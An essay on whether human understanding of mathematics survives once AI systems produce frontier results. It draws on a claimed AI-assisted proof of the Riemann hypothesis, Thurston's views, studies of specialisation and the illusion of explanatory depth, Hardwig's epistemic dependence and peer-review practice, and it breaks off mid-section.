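# Human understanding of a field when few people, or none, can reach its frontier

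## The argument that little has changed, and what it means for understanding to survive

A field's frontier is its newest and hardest results, which only trained specialists can follow, if anyone can. Most people have never understood the frontier of mathematics or any other science. People still say that humanity understands these fields, meaning roughly that specialists somewhere could explain the results, that universities train more specialists, and that all of them draw on libraries and instruments. AI systems have now begun to produce frontier results, including some that no specialist can yet explain. Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether this changes what humanity can claim to understand, or only adds a tool to a system that never required most people to understand the frontier.

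On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. It sets the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof consists of some 17 million lines of code. Computers checked it within a day, but no person had read it through. Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding it (Fukui 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*).

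A human proof would have had few readers too. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that one specialist had been reading the draft for months, and that within hours of its posting other readers, using AI models, reported problems. Even if the draft had been sound, very few people could have followed it to the end. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at roughly 8,000, and most of them work on something else. All but a few people would have had to take either proof on trust.

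### The continuity argument

Some people conclude from facts like these that little has changed. They argue that most of us have always depended on others and on tools for frontier knowledge, so depending on AI is a difference of degree. The economics commentator Noah Smith comes closest to stating this continuity argument in full, in Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*. In Smith's account, science was always mostly collective, with researchers learning a piece of what society already knew, adding a little from their own experience, and reporting the mixture back to a "world-mind" made up of universities, companies, governments and personal networks. Smith sees AI as a new world-mind that does the same collecting. Smith expects society to keep paying mathematicians to understand what AI discovers, and thinks that for the overwhelming majority "that situation will feel no different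 than what prevails today".

Here is the argument in steps, each with the finding that would defeat it.

1. Few people ever reached the frontier. This is false if teaching and popular explanation in fact spread the newest results widely, so that many people held a usable part of them.
2. We credit humanity with understanding all the same. The credit is only a manner of speaking if groups cannot understand anything and only their members can.
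3. The credit rests on a network of people, institutions and tools. This is wrong, or at least half the story, if the network merely passes understanding along and every chain of trust has to end in a person who grasps the reasons.
4. AI is one more part of the network. This fails if AI systems differ from colleagues and instruments in a way that matters for trust. People can press a colleague for reasons and can find out how a telescope works; with an AI system they may be able to do neither.
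5. So human understanding survives. Even if everything above is true, this does not follow if the enlarged network delivers true results but no longer turns them into ideas that people can use, no longer trains successors, or takes the choice of questions out of people's hands.

Smith's description of the old network gives a reason to hesitate over the fourth step. Mathematicians had to express a theorem in terms that one graduate student could learn or one professor could teach. Smith treats this requirement as a bottleneck that AI removes, but it also guaranteed that somebody understood each piece of what humanity was supposed to understand. The guarantee held even for the classification of the finite simple groups, a result spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. No referee ever read the whole result, Fukui notes, but each article had an author who understood it. A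 field can keep this guarantee with only a handful of experts but not with none, so the small number of experts in the past does not settle the matter by itself.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

A proof is an argument from accepted assumptions to a conclusion in which each step follows from what came before. A formal proof is written in a logical language, in enough detail for a program to check every step. People and AI systems write formal proofs in software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, which checks them. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a sequence of statements, each of which either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, one of the form "A" and the other of the form "A implies this". A sequence can satisfy Hilbert's definition without any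 reader seeing why the last statement holds.

A small theorem illustrates the difference. The running totals of the odd numbers, starting from 1, are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, all of them squares. The theorem is that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*².

One proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² uses induction, which means showing that a statement holds for the first number and that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. For *n* = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². If the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*², then adding the next odd number, 2*k* + 1, gives *k*² + 2*k* + 1, which is (*k* + 1)². The statement holds for 1, so it also holds for 2, then for 3, and so on.

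The other proof is a picture.

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The square contains one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Each odd number counts the entries in an L-shaped layer around the square before it. Enlarging a square of side *k* by one takes *k* new entries along one edge, *k* along the other, and one for the corner, which makes 2*k* + 1, the next odd number.

The two proofs share their arithmetic. Someone who has only checked the induction line by line knows that the theorem is true but may still wonder what squares have to do with it. Seeing the layers lets a person explain the theorem to a child and extend it. Even numbers must build up a rectangle in the same way, so that 2 + 4 + … + 2*n* = *n*(*n* + 1), and the shells around a growing cube, which contain 1, 7 and 19 small cubes, must add up to *n*³. Some readers will get all this from the algebra alone. Understanding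 something means grasping why it is true and how it connects to other things, and people who understand it can explain, use and extend it, however they came to understand it.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, builds a theory on that last point. Avigad's example goes back to Diophantus: if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. Multiplying everything out proves this in four lines of school algebra but doesn't explain why it is true. Using complex numbers with whole-number parts makes it almost obvious, because a sum of two squares is the product of such a number, a + bi, and its mirror image, a − bi. If proofs served only to establish truth, nobody would want the second one. Avigad also quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that most people, after checking each step of a proof, still want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another.

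Avigad proposes that understanding a piece of mathematics means being able to justify each inference, but also to find the proof and others like it, to recognise when a general result covers a particular case, and to tell good moves from bad ones. The evidence is how people talk about understanding when pressed. A teacher asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. On this account, understanding comes in degrees and can be tested. Avigad deliberately leaves open who or what has these abilities, which may belong to a student, a research community, an algorithm or a neural network.

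A drawback of that neutrality is that Avigad's theory alone gives no reason to mind if Claude understands the Riemann proof and no person does. On Avigad's account, Claude understands the proof if it can do with it what a master of the proof could do. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, define understanding differently, as an intellectual grasp of an organised body of ideas, clear enough that one can interrogate it, and they leave open whether machines have it. The two accounts agree that no person yet understands the proof. Hadari and Koberda observe that when the checks on it finished, mathematicians could say publicly why they accepted the theorem, but not yet why the argument works, which of its ideas matter, or where else those ideas might lead.

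### Thurston on the aim of mathematics

When asked why it matters that people understand a theorem if it is certain, mathematicians usually cite William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston, a geometer who had won the Fields Medal, thought that "How do mathematicians prove theorems?" was a bad question to start from, and preferred "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" In his view, theorems and proofs are a means, and "what we are producing is human understanding."

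In support, Thurston cited the controversy after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation in 1976 to prove that four colours suffice for any map. He thought it had little to do with doubts about correctness and reflected a desire to understand the proof as well as know the result. He also noted that mathematicians think of the derivative in at least seven ways, among them as a slope, a speed, a limit and a best linear approximation, and that the differences start to disappear once someone writes the definitions out formally. As a graduate student, he had found mathematical knowledge in the minds and social fabric of the people working on a topic, with written documents as support. Inside a subfield, one person can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, but the same proof takes an hour as a lecture and 15 or 20 pages as a paper. Outside the subfield, most of the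 audience at an average talk gets little from it.

Thurston was also defending himself in the essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had proposed separating speculative from rigorous mathematics, and had used his work as an example of insight without a fully published proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) complains that people who quote Thurston often forget this. Jaffe and Quinn answered, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. Their caution was reasonable, because the essay reports one exceptional career. Mathematicians still don't all share Thurston's view. Braverman describes colleagues who see the field more as a competitive sport, and others for whom joy, education or applications come first.

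The essay does establish that the view is older than the machines. This matters for the charge, now common on social media, that mathematicians discovered their love of understanding only when AI began to prove hard theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London discusses the charge in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) on his blog, Xena. He grants that a few years ago many mathematicians would have agreed that the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems, but replies that experts had known for decades that the winning results also brought new understanding. Because the two came together, nobody had to say which one they valued. Vakil made the same point on a July 2026 panel in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), saying that mathematicians always valued understanding but used various proxies for it, which they now have to examine.

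*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine that produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, a few years before Andrew Wiles's proof. The question would have been settled, but mathematicians would still have had to find all the ideas that make Wiles's proof important. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale, in an example that Xena relays from Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who refuses to use AI. It concerns elliptic curves, a kind of equation that number theorists grade by "rank". The record curve of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation, but the new ones of rank 30 and 31 came only as equations. Scholze commented that "we didn't *learn* anything really".

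### Four meanings of survival

"Human understanding of number theory survives" can mean at least four things, and the argument that little has changed is much more plausible for some than for others.

Understanding of a field can survive in the sense that at least one person understands it. This understanding is real and lasts as long as that person does. Thurston's theorem on the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces was in this position for a while around 1980. Thurston had a complete proof, but he wrote that "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community".

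The survival of understanding can mean that a community understands the field collectively. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain some parts of that proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for the analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts. Such a group might together understand a whole argument that no member understands alone.

In a weaker sense, understanding survives if a trained person could come to understand a result, even though nobody does at present. AI results can meet this condition. Alex Kontorovich, on the panel that Quanta Magazine recorded, described how an AI system refuted a well-known conjecture about distances between points, and how people used its ideas a week later to settle an unrelated problem. It is still unclear whether the Riemann proof meets the condition. A 265-page guide to it by Michael Rubinstein and several AI models still rests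 on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the guide a work in progress. When a result is known to be true but has not been explained, Fukui calls the gap an "understanding debt", a term that assumes somebody will be able to find the explanation. Hadari and Koberda consider a future in which nobody can, because no human could comprehend the frontier even with a superintelligent AI as tutor.

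In the weakest sense, understanding survives if the record exists and people can consult it. The theory of foliations, Thurston's first subject, shows that such a record may preserve little understanding. He proved its main theorems so fast that within a couple of years other mathematicians were advising students to stay away. The papers remained, but they assumed a background that he had not written down, and by 1994 he thought that few mathematicians understood nearly as much as people in the field had at its height. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes the general conclusion he drew late in life: "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians".

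If understanding survives as long as a record of it does, the continuity argument holds but is nearly trivial, since 17 million lines of code are a record. If an individual or a community has to hold the understanding, the Riemann proof was a counterexample when the checks finished, though perhaps a temporary one. The choice between these definitions also matters for epistemic agency, the capacity of a person or community to choose its questions, weigh reasons, and accept, reject or revise beliefs on its own judgment. Mathematicians who have a checked proof but don't understand it have good grounds to accept the Riemann hypothesis, but much less basis for judging whether the method would work for another function or which problem to try it on next.

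## How unevenly understanding was spread before AI

The continuity argument begins with the premise that few people ever reached the frontier. Economists have come close to testing this by measuring how long researchers take to make a first contribution and how many fields they contribute to afterwards. Psychologists have tested how much everyone else understands and how much they think they understand. The findings mostly support the premise. They are also consistent with people having stood at every distance from the frontier and being able to move closer by training, which matters when a machine, rather than a person, is at the frontier.

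### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that as knowledge accumulates, researchers have more to learn before they can add to it. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialise, which makes them depend on collaborators.

In Jones's model, an innovator chooses a breadth of expertise, *b*, in an area whose knowledge has depth *D*. The amount to learn is *b* × *D*, and the cost of learning it is that amount raised to some positive power. If *D* doubles and the innovator's spending on education stays the same, *b* must halve, so work that one person used to do may take two people.

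Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the trend was upward in each of 36 technological categories. Patents don't list inventors' ages, so Jones used a program to look inventors up by name and zip code on a public birthday website and found about 56,000 matches. Among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. Among solo inventors, the chance of changing fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6% a decade. The age result is the weakest of the three because the matched inventors were not a random sample.

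Inventors' average age at first patent hardly varied between technologies. It was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, and no different in furniture than in nuclear and X-ray technology. But when a patent built on a larger tree of earlier patents, teams were bigger and solo inventors changed fields less often. People entering a deep field apparently learn a narrower part of it instead of studying much longer than people entering a shallow one.

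Mathematicians have changed in similar ways. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) collected data on 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years, and added their years of birth from public sources. Researchers became older when they first published in one of these journals, and articles gained more co-authors. Single-author articles also came to cite more references, an increase that can't be explained by the growing number of co-authors. Stiffer competition for space in top journals might explain some of the rise in age. Brendel and Schweitzer found a similar rise in age among their fellow economists over 45 years (*A burden of knowledge creation in academic research*, 2021).

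Borjas and Doran, in *The Specialization of Scientists*, measured breadth more directly. Editors at the American Mathematical Society sort every paper they review into one of 63 subfields, such as harmonic analysis. People who began publishing in the late 1940s published in an average of about 3.8 subfields over the next 30 years, and people who began in the late 1970s published in 2.9. The earliest group took 18 years on average to reach a third subfield, while those who started between 1969 and 1980 took about 30.

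This narrowing stopped around 1990, and Borjas and Doran think teamwork is the reason. The more authors a paper has, the more likely it is to be in a subfield that is new to any one of them. Borjas and Doran point out that a mathematician can supply a proof for a paper on fluid mechanics without learning any physics. But people who had entered a subfield with co-authors were more likely to publish in it alone later, so some of the added breadth is probably real.

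Mathematicians can specialize more narrowly without each result losing readers. Borjas and Doran counted about 26,000 people who published at least one paper between 1951 and 1960, and about 197,000 between 1991 and 2000. The population grew more than sevenfold while the number of subfields in a career fell by about a quarter, so a typical subfield had far more people in it.

### A test from the end of the Soviet Union

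Larger teams and narrower careers could have other causes, such as cheaper travel or changing ideas about who deserves to be an author. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used the collapse of the Soviet Union to isolate the effect of knowledge. Until about 1990 the Soviet government prevented most of its mathematicians from publishing or travelling abroad. After the collapse, a large body of unfamiliar work reached other countries within a few years. Far more of it was in subfields where Soviet mathematicians were strong, such as partial differential equations, than in others, such as abstract harmonic analysis.

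The three economists compared papers from the 20 years before 1990 with papers from the 20 years after, leaving out any with Soviet authors. In the subfields with a lot of Soviet work, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 to 1.78. In the others it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After allowing for other differences between subfields, they estimated that the Soviet work had made teams about 8% larger. Mathematicians in the affected subfields also cited more Soviet papers and became more specialised.

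The pattern also appeared in Japanese journals, although Japan received few Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs from emigrants is unlikely to have caused it. The published version of the study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), adds that the effect did not depend on how many Soviet scholars lived in a country. These findings are good evidence that a sudden addition to knowledge makes people specialise and collaborate. The addition probably explains only part of the trend, though, since teams grew by nearly a quarter even in subfields with little Soviet work to absorb.

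### How many people can follow a research paper

All these studies count what people publish, but most researchers can follow more than they could have written. The figures for how many people can read a given paper are guesses by people who know the profession. In their satirical portrait *The Ideal Mathematician* (reposted in 2017), Davis and Hersh put the number at a few dozen specialists, or at most a few hundred. They added that the group had existed for only a few decades and might well die out in another few.

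In *The Reader Number* (Hybrid Horizons, 2026), Carlo Iacono, who runs a university library, proposes the term "reader number" for the number of living people who could state a result, explain conceptually why it is true, and say what follows from it. For Pythagoras's theorem, the reader number is in the millions. Iacono guesses that for most published theorems it is in the low dozens and always has been, but says nobody has measured it.

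Mathematicians' own accounts suggest that understanding falls off quickly outside a specialty. In Why Evolution Is True's *Rosenhouse on math jargon* (2011), the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse says that a mathematician from another area won't get past the first sentence of a typical abstract. Thurston thought that mathematicians give up on even the basic concepts of neighbouring subfields unless they met them as graduate students. Rosenhouse found evolutionary biology easier to follow. Though an amateur in that field, he could often understand a paper's introduction and discussion well enough to explain the gist. Mathematics may therefore be an extreme case, and a poor guide to how other sciences would cope with a frontier that only machines had reached.

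Citations suggest that mathematicians tend to use the work of people fairly close to them in the co-authorship network. In *How do mathematicians publish?*, Hulek and Teschke (2023) found that a typical chain of co-authors linking someone who cites a paper to someone who wrote it has three links, compared with five between two mathematicians in the main network generally. This is a weak measure of understanding, because people cite papers they have only skimmed and read others they never cite.

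Hulek and Teschke also found that 44% of the authors in their database had published only one paper, and the median was two. Many of them probably reached the frontier of one small area during a doctorate and then left. Even referees may not follow a whole paper. In some fields, papers routinely run to more than a hundred pages, and Klowden and Tao (2026) observe in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that referees don't always check these line by line unless the result is very important.

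### What the public understands, and thinks it understands

Few people outside universities try to read research papers, and psychologists have learned more about people's understanding by asking about everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known experiment, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as can openers and zippers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

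People rated their understanding of the items higher before trying to explain them than afterwards. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for national capitals, film plots or recipes, so a general habit of overrating oneself can't fully explain it. Other researchers have found it in children and in experts. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. They had expected people who felt powerful to be more prone to it, but power made little difference.

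Keil has suggested a kinder interpretation, which *Scaffolding informed consent* takes up. People think they know how a zipper works because they rely on others who do. The knowledge exists, but they are mistaken about who has it. If Keil is right, the illusion depends on a division of labour that normally works, and it would become a more serious mistake if nobody had the knowledge any longer.

Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested whether people feel they understand something better when they are told that others understand it. They made up natural phenomena, including a glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain, and described them briefly without explaining them. Some participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others read that scientists did not. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports the results of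 four online experiments with nearly 700 people.

In the first experiment, 69 participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon at 2.42 out of 7 on average when scientists understood it and 1.79 when they did not. The second, with 106 people, added a case in which scientists understood the phenomenon but the government kept the explanation secret. The averages were 1.93 when scientists understood and could share what they knew, 1.77 when the explanation was secret, and 1.63 when scientists didn't understand. The effect appeared again in a third experiment, with 244 people, whether the phenomena were presented as easy or hard to understand, which makes it less likely that people were only trying not to look ignorant. In the fourth, 257 people saw a reminder that a description is not an explanation, but they still rated their understanding higher when scientists understood the phenomenon,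 at 2.10 compared with 1.90.

Sloman and Rabb concluded that people live in a "community of knowledge" and don't fully separate what they know from what others know. But the average ratings were all near the bottom of the scale, so participants mostly realised that they didn't understand helium rain. Hearing about the scientists moved the averages by between a fifth and two-thirds of a point.

Later studies have also found the effect. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found it in China. Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, found it among 291 American participants, where the scientists' understanding accounted for about 12% of the variation in people's ratings of their own. Whether the report came from a local newspaper or an academic journal made no difference. But participants who read that scientists had an explanation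 were also more likely to say that they had received one themselves, although the text contained none. Jones and Haga see this as part of the effect, but some participants may have read carelessly and mistaken a sentence about an explanation for the explanation itself.

Noah Smith could therefore be right that most people will feel no difference, even if a lot has changed. If people's sense of how much they understand depends partly on what they hear about experts, it could stay the same while experts' understanding shrank, at least until the public found out.

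AI systems might also directly inflate people's sense of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people tend to think they know whatever they can easily look up, and that this illusion will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get. People may also mistake a shallow answer for a deep one because they trust its source. This is a prediction, but it has some support from earlier findings, cited in *Scaffolding informed consent*, that people claim to know more when they have internet access.

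The experts in the community-of-knowledge experiments were human, and the results give reasons both for and against expecting the same effect with an AI system. In Jones and Haga's second study, a mock court hearing with 396 participants, an expert witness's claim to understand some science made people more confident that they understood it too. The effect depended on how similar they felt to the witness, and many people may not feel similar to an AI system. Access mattered in the secrecy experiment, though, and an AI system will offer an explanation to anyone who asks. A direct test would repeat Sloman and Rabb's first experiment with a third group, who would read that an AI system understands the phenomenon but no scientist does.

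### One more step, or no stairs

Understanding of a field varies by degrees between specialists and laypeople. A specialist may take in a new proof in minutes, while a mathematician from another area needs weeks, a student needs years, and a layperson would first have to become a student. People often move closer to the specialist's level. The mathematicians Borjas and Doran studied did reach a third subfield, though slowly. Thurston knew mathematicians who were comfortable in several subfields and served as bridges between them. Universities routinely teach undergraduates general relativity and quantum mechanics, which were once at the frontier of physics.

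A result that only a machine has reached differs in kind from earlier human results only if no amount of training would let a person understand it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science by an internal model called Astra. According to Iacono, people with thousands of hours of mathematics behind them said that they would need weeks to read each result, and that friends with doctorates were no better placed because the results came from so many areas. Mathematicians are in roughly the same position with a human paper from a distant subfield. In Iacono's terms the reader number was low but not zero, since the manuscripts included thanks to several mathematicians who had read them closely.

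Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) argues that people will keep up. Humans have always handled complexity by inventing more powerful abstractions, which is how thousands of years of science now fit into an undergraduate degree. AI systems could compress their own findings in the same way. People might then skip some steps of a proof, just as nobody today checks a program's multiplication of two large numbers.

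The history is encouraging, but the people who condensed relativity into a course already understood it. The comparison with multiplication has a similar weakness. Someone who trusts a program to multiply knows what multiplication is and could work through a small case by hand, whereas a reader who skips a step in a machine proof because no person can follow it has no small case to work through.

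The Soviet episode is perhaps the closest precedent for a field's frontier being advanced from outside. Western mathematicians had played no part in a large body of advanced work, and they absorbed it by specialising and forming larger teams. But people had written that work and taught students to understand it. Klowden and Tao write that a good human proof shows readers which parts matter most to the argument, which are new and which are routine. They expect mathematicians to meet more and more proofs produced without the reasoning that people would need to discover or understand them. A machine may still be able to explain such a proof afterwards, which would give people a way to reach the frontier.

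Smith, who is not very worried, also expects solutions to become harder to understand. He writes in Noahpinion that understanding a solution is generally easier than finding one, but that AI will lead to problems so hard that understanding its solutions will take as much effort as solving a famous open problem once took without a machine. People could still work their way up to that understanding, but only the few willing to spend a career on one part of a field would do so.

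The studies of inventors and mathematicians can't show that a field could have done without its few experts, since expertise can be both rare and indispensable. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor joined him in developing it, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, an engineer named Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

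## Relying on the word of other people

Hoff and Mazor could build on Faggin's knowledge without acquiring it. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means believing something with good reason while relying on other people, or a tool, for grounds one lacks. Between people, it usually works through testimony, or learning something by taking another person's word for it. Testimony connects most of the people in the network that the continuity argument describes, so it matters what testimony can pass on.

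### Hardwig's argument

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig admits that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believes that relativity is correct, but after struggling unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, he suspects he could never follow the evidence for it, however hard he tried.

Hardwig thinks such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose A has evidence for a statement *p* and B has none, but B has good reason to think A has done the necessary research. B then has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig argues that this makes it rational for B to believe *p* too, even if B could not do the research, assess A's evidence or understand it. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society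 learned more.

B's reasons are odd because they support A's competence but add nothing to the case for *p*. Hardwig infers from this that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, since nobody can establish a claim just by finding out what other people believe about it.

He also concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may think of a devastating objection, but only people with the expert's training can judge how good it is. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer for other reasons, such as suspecting that the expert is lying, has a stake in the result or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter less among experts, who can test an argument on its merits and will detect a colleague's bias.

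Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, who measured how often a beam of light produced a rare kind of particle. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups in different regions then examined more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require.

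Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of five people:

- A knows *m*.
- B knows *n*.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and that *m* implies *o*.
- D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and that *n* and *o* together imply *p*.
- E knows that D knows *p*.

No one in the chain has all the evidence for *p*. If *p* is nevertheless known, Hardwig sees two possibilities. One is that D and E know *p* "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that only the community of five knows *p*. The second gives up the idea that a knower must be a person, but Hardwig suspects it will be easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that a knower must understand what it knows and have the evidence for it.

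D and E can still know *p* vicariously if a machine replaces A, provided they have good reason to think the machine reliable. But if knowing *p* requires having the evidence and understanding it, the four remaining people don't know *p* even together, and only a community that includes the machine could know it.

### Trust in people's character

In his second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that researchers often can't establish that a colleague in another specialty has good reasons, so they must trust the colleague to be truthful, competent and conscientious. He doubted that self-interest would keep people honest, since cheats are caught too rarely. Kappel, in *Believing on Trust* (2014), quotes his conclusion that scientists have "no alternative to trust", which for Hardwig includes trust in one another's character.

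Hardwig defends at length the principle that if A knows that B knows *p*, then A knows *p*. Kappel finds this puzzling, because nobody can know something false, so A can infer *p* from the fact that B knows it, without any trust. Kappel thinks trust comes in when A lacks sufficient evidence that B has done the work. In his view, trust is then a disposition to believe a source without first reasoning about its reliability. It can yield knowledge if the person trusts selectively and would stop on meeting contrary evidence. Other philosophers, including Jonathan Adler and Elizabeth Fricker, reply to Hardwig that people usually have indirect evidence about their informants, such as confirmation from several sources or a history of successful predictions.

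### How mathematicians check one another

*Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) describes how many mathematicians use published theorems as black boxes, even though the proofs are there for any trained person to check. It cites Thomas Hales on a fundamental theorem in geometry whose proof, by Frederick Almgren, runs to 1,728 pages. Hales thought he would be very fortunate to get through the proof in a year, so he wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough to justify citing the theorem.

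People who cite such a theorem rely on referees, the experts journals ask to assess papers. Geist and colleagues surveyed 27 journal editors, and 13 replied. Six wanted referees to check every proof in detail, and five wanted them to check some. On average, the editors thought only 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. The sample is tiny, but Greiffenhagen's much larger study, *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), had similar findings. It drew on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors, and 100 technical reports by referees.

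Most mathematics papers have a single referee, who typically spends eight to ten hours reviewing the paper. Referees usually look for the structure of the argument, find the few places that require something new, and study those closely rather than reading line by line. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because anyone who had worked on the problem knew that the difficulty must be there. Referees may skip a step that looks plausible. They also give more benefit of the doubt to authors with a good record, though only in the areas where those authors earned that record.

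Referees rarely find an outright mistake. More often, they ask the author to explain a step they can't follow. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the referee Nick Katz emailed him questions, and Wiles answered them until he reached one he couldn't. That question exposed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof.

Mathematicians differ in how much they rely on this system. In a survey of 118 American mathematicians, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because a journal had published it. Dreher and Heinze suspected that inexperience explained some of this, because over half of that sample had never refereed a paper. Their study, *Mathematicians’ Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs* (2018), surveyed 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at a leading research institute. This group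 agreed most strongly with accepting a theorem after checking its proof step by step, and least with accepting it because a journal had published it. Still, only a minority rejected every criterion except their own full check. Full professors trusted journals less than postdocs did. All these answers are self-reported, and mathematicians may overestimate how much they check.

Many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they build on it without reading it themselves. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2021) argue in *The role of testimony in mathematics* that this is sensible, because experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways, so each is likely to catch errors the others would miss.

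### A proof that rests on a hundred others

Relying on other people's results could be fragile. Suppose a proof depends on 100 cited results, each with a 0.99 probability of being right, and that errors occur independently. The probability that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. For that probability to reach 0.95, each result could have no more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong. The cited papers also rely on other papers, which makes the problem worse.

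The calculation leaves out most of what happens to a result after publication. If it described the literature accurately, a large part of mathematics would regularly turn out to be wrong. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study think that serious mistakes are fairly rare, and they remember the exceptions as stories.

People usually discover mistakes when they try to use a result or prove it another way, and often it is the author who finds them. The most cited results therefore get the most scrutiny, while an error in a paper nobody reads may survive but does little harm. If each new use of a wrong result has an even chance of exposing the mistake, only one wrong result in eight remains undetected after three independent uses, and the probability that all 100 results are right rises to about 0.88.

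Mathematicians can also repair a proof. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses flawed proofs that people could correct because the overall plan was robust, and accepted proofs that turned out to be fundamentally wrong. If nine in ten of the remaining mistakes are repairable, so that the theorem is true anyway, the probability that all 100 theorems are true is about 0.99. The figures for exposure and repair are invented, but they show that modest rates of correction can make a literature much more reliable than the first calculation suggests.

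Mathematicians also compare new claims with independent work. In 1984 Louis de Branges of Purdue University was trying to prove the Bieberbach conjecture, a 68-year-old statement about the size of the coefficients of certain functions, and his argument reduced the conjecture to an inequality. Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that a colleague, Walter Gautschi, tested the inequality by computer and confirmed the conjecture for the first 25 coefficients. Gautschi then contacted Richard Askey, who had proved the inequality with George Gasper some years before. De Branges could rely on their theorem more safely because they had not proved it to help him.

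These corrections can fail for a long time, even when an excellent mathematician is involved. In 1991 Vladimir Voevodsky published a false theorem. Another mathematician published a counterexample seven years later. According to Hybrid Horizons, Voevodsky read it, decided the other mathematician was mistaken, and didn't find his own error until 2013.

The checks also depend on people understanding what they use. A referee notices a suspicious lemma because it conflicts with their understanding of the area. A single error can invalidate a long proof, but Avigad suggests that mathematicians can still be confident in their proofs because they understand them, not because they check every inference. If people began citing machine results that nobody understood, reusing those results would expose fewer errors unless computers took over the checking.

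### Whether understanding can be handed over

In Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods*, a patient learns from a trustworthy doctor that vaccines are safe, but does not yet understand why.

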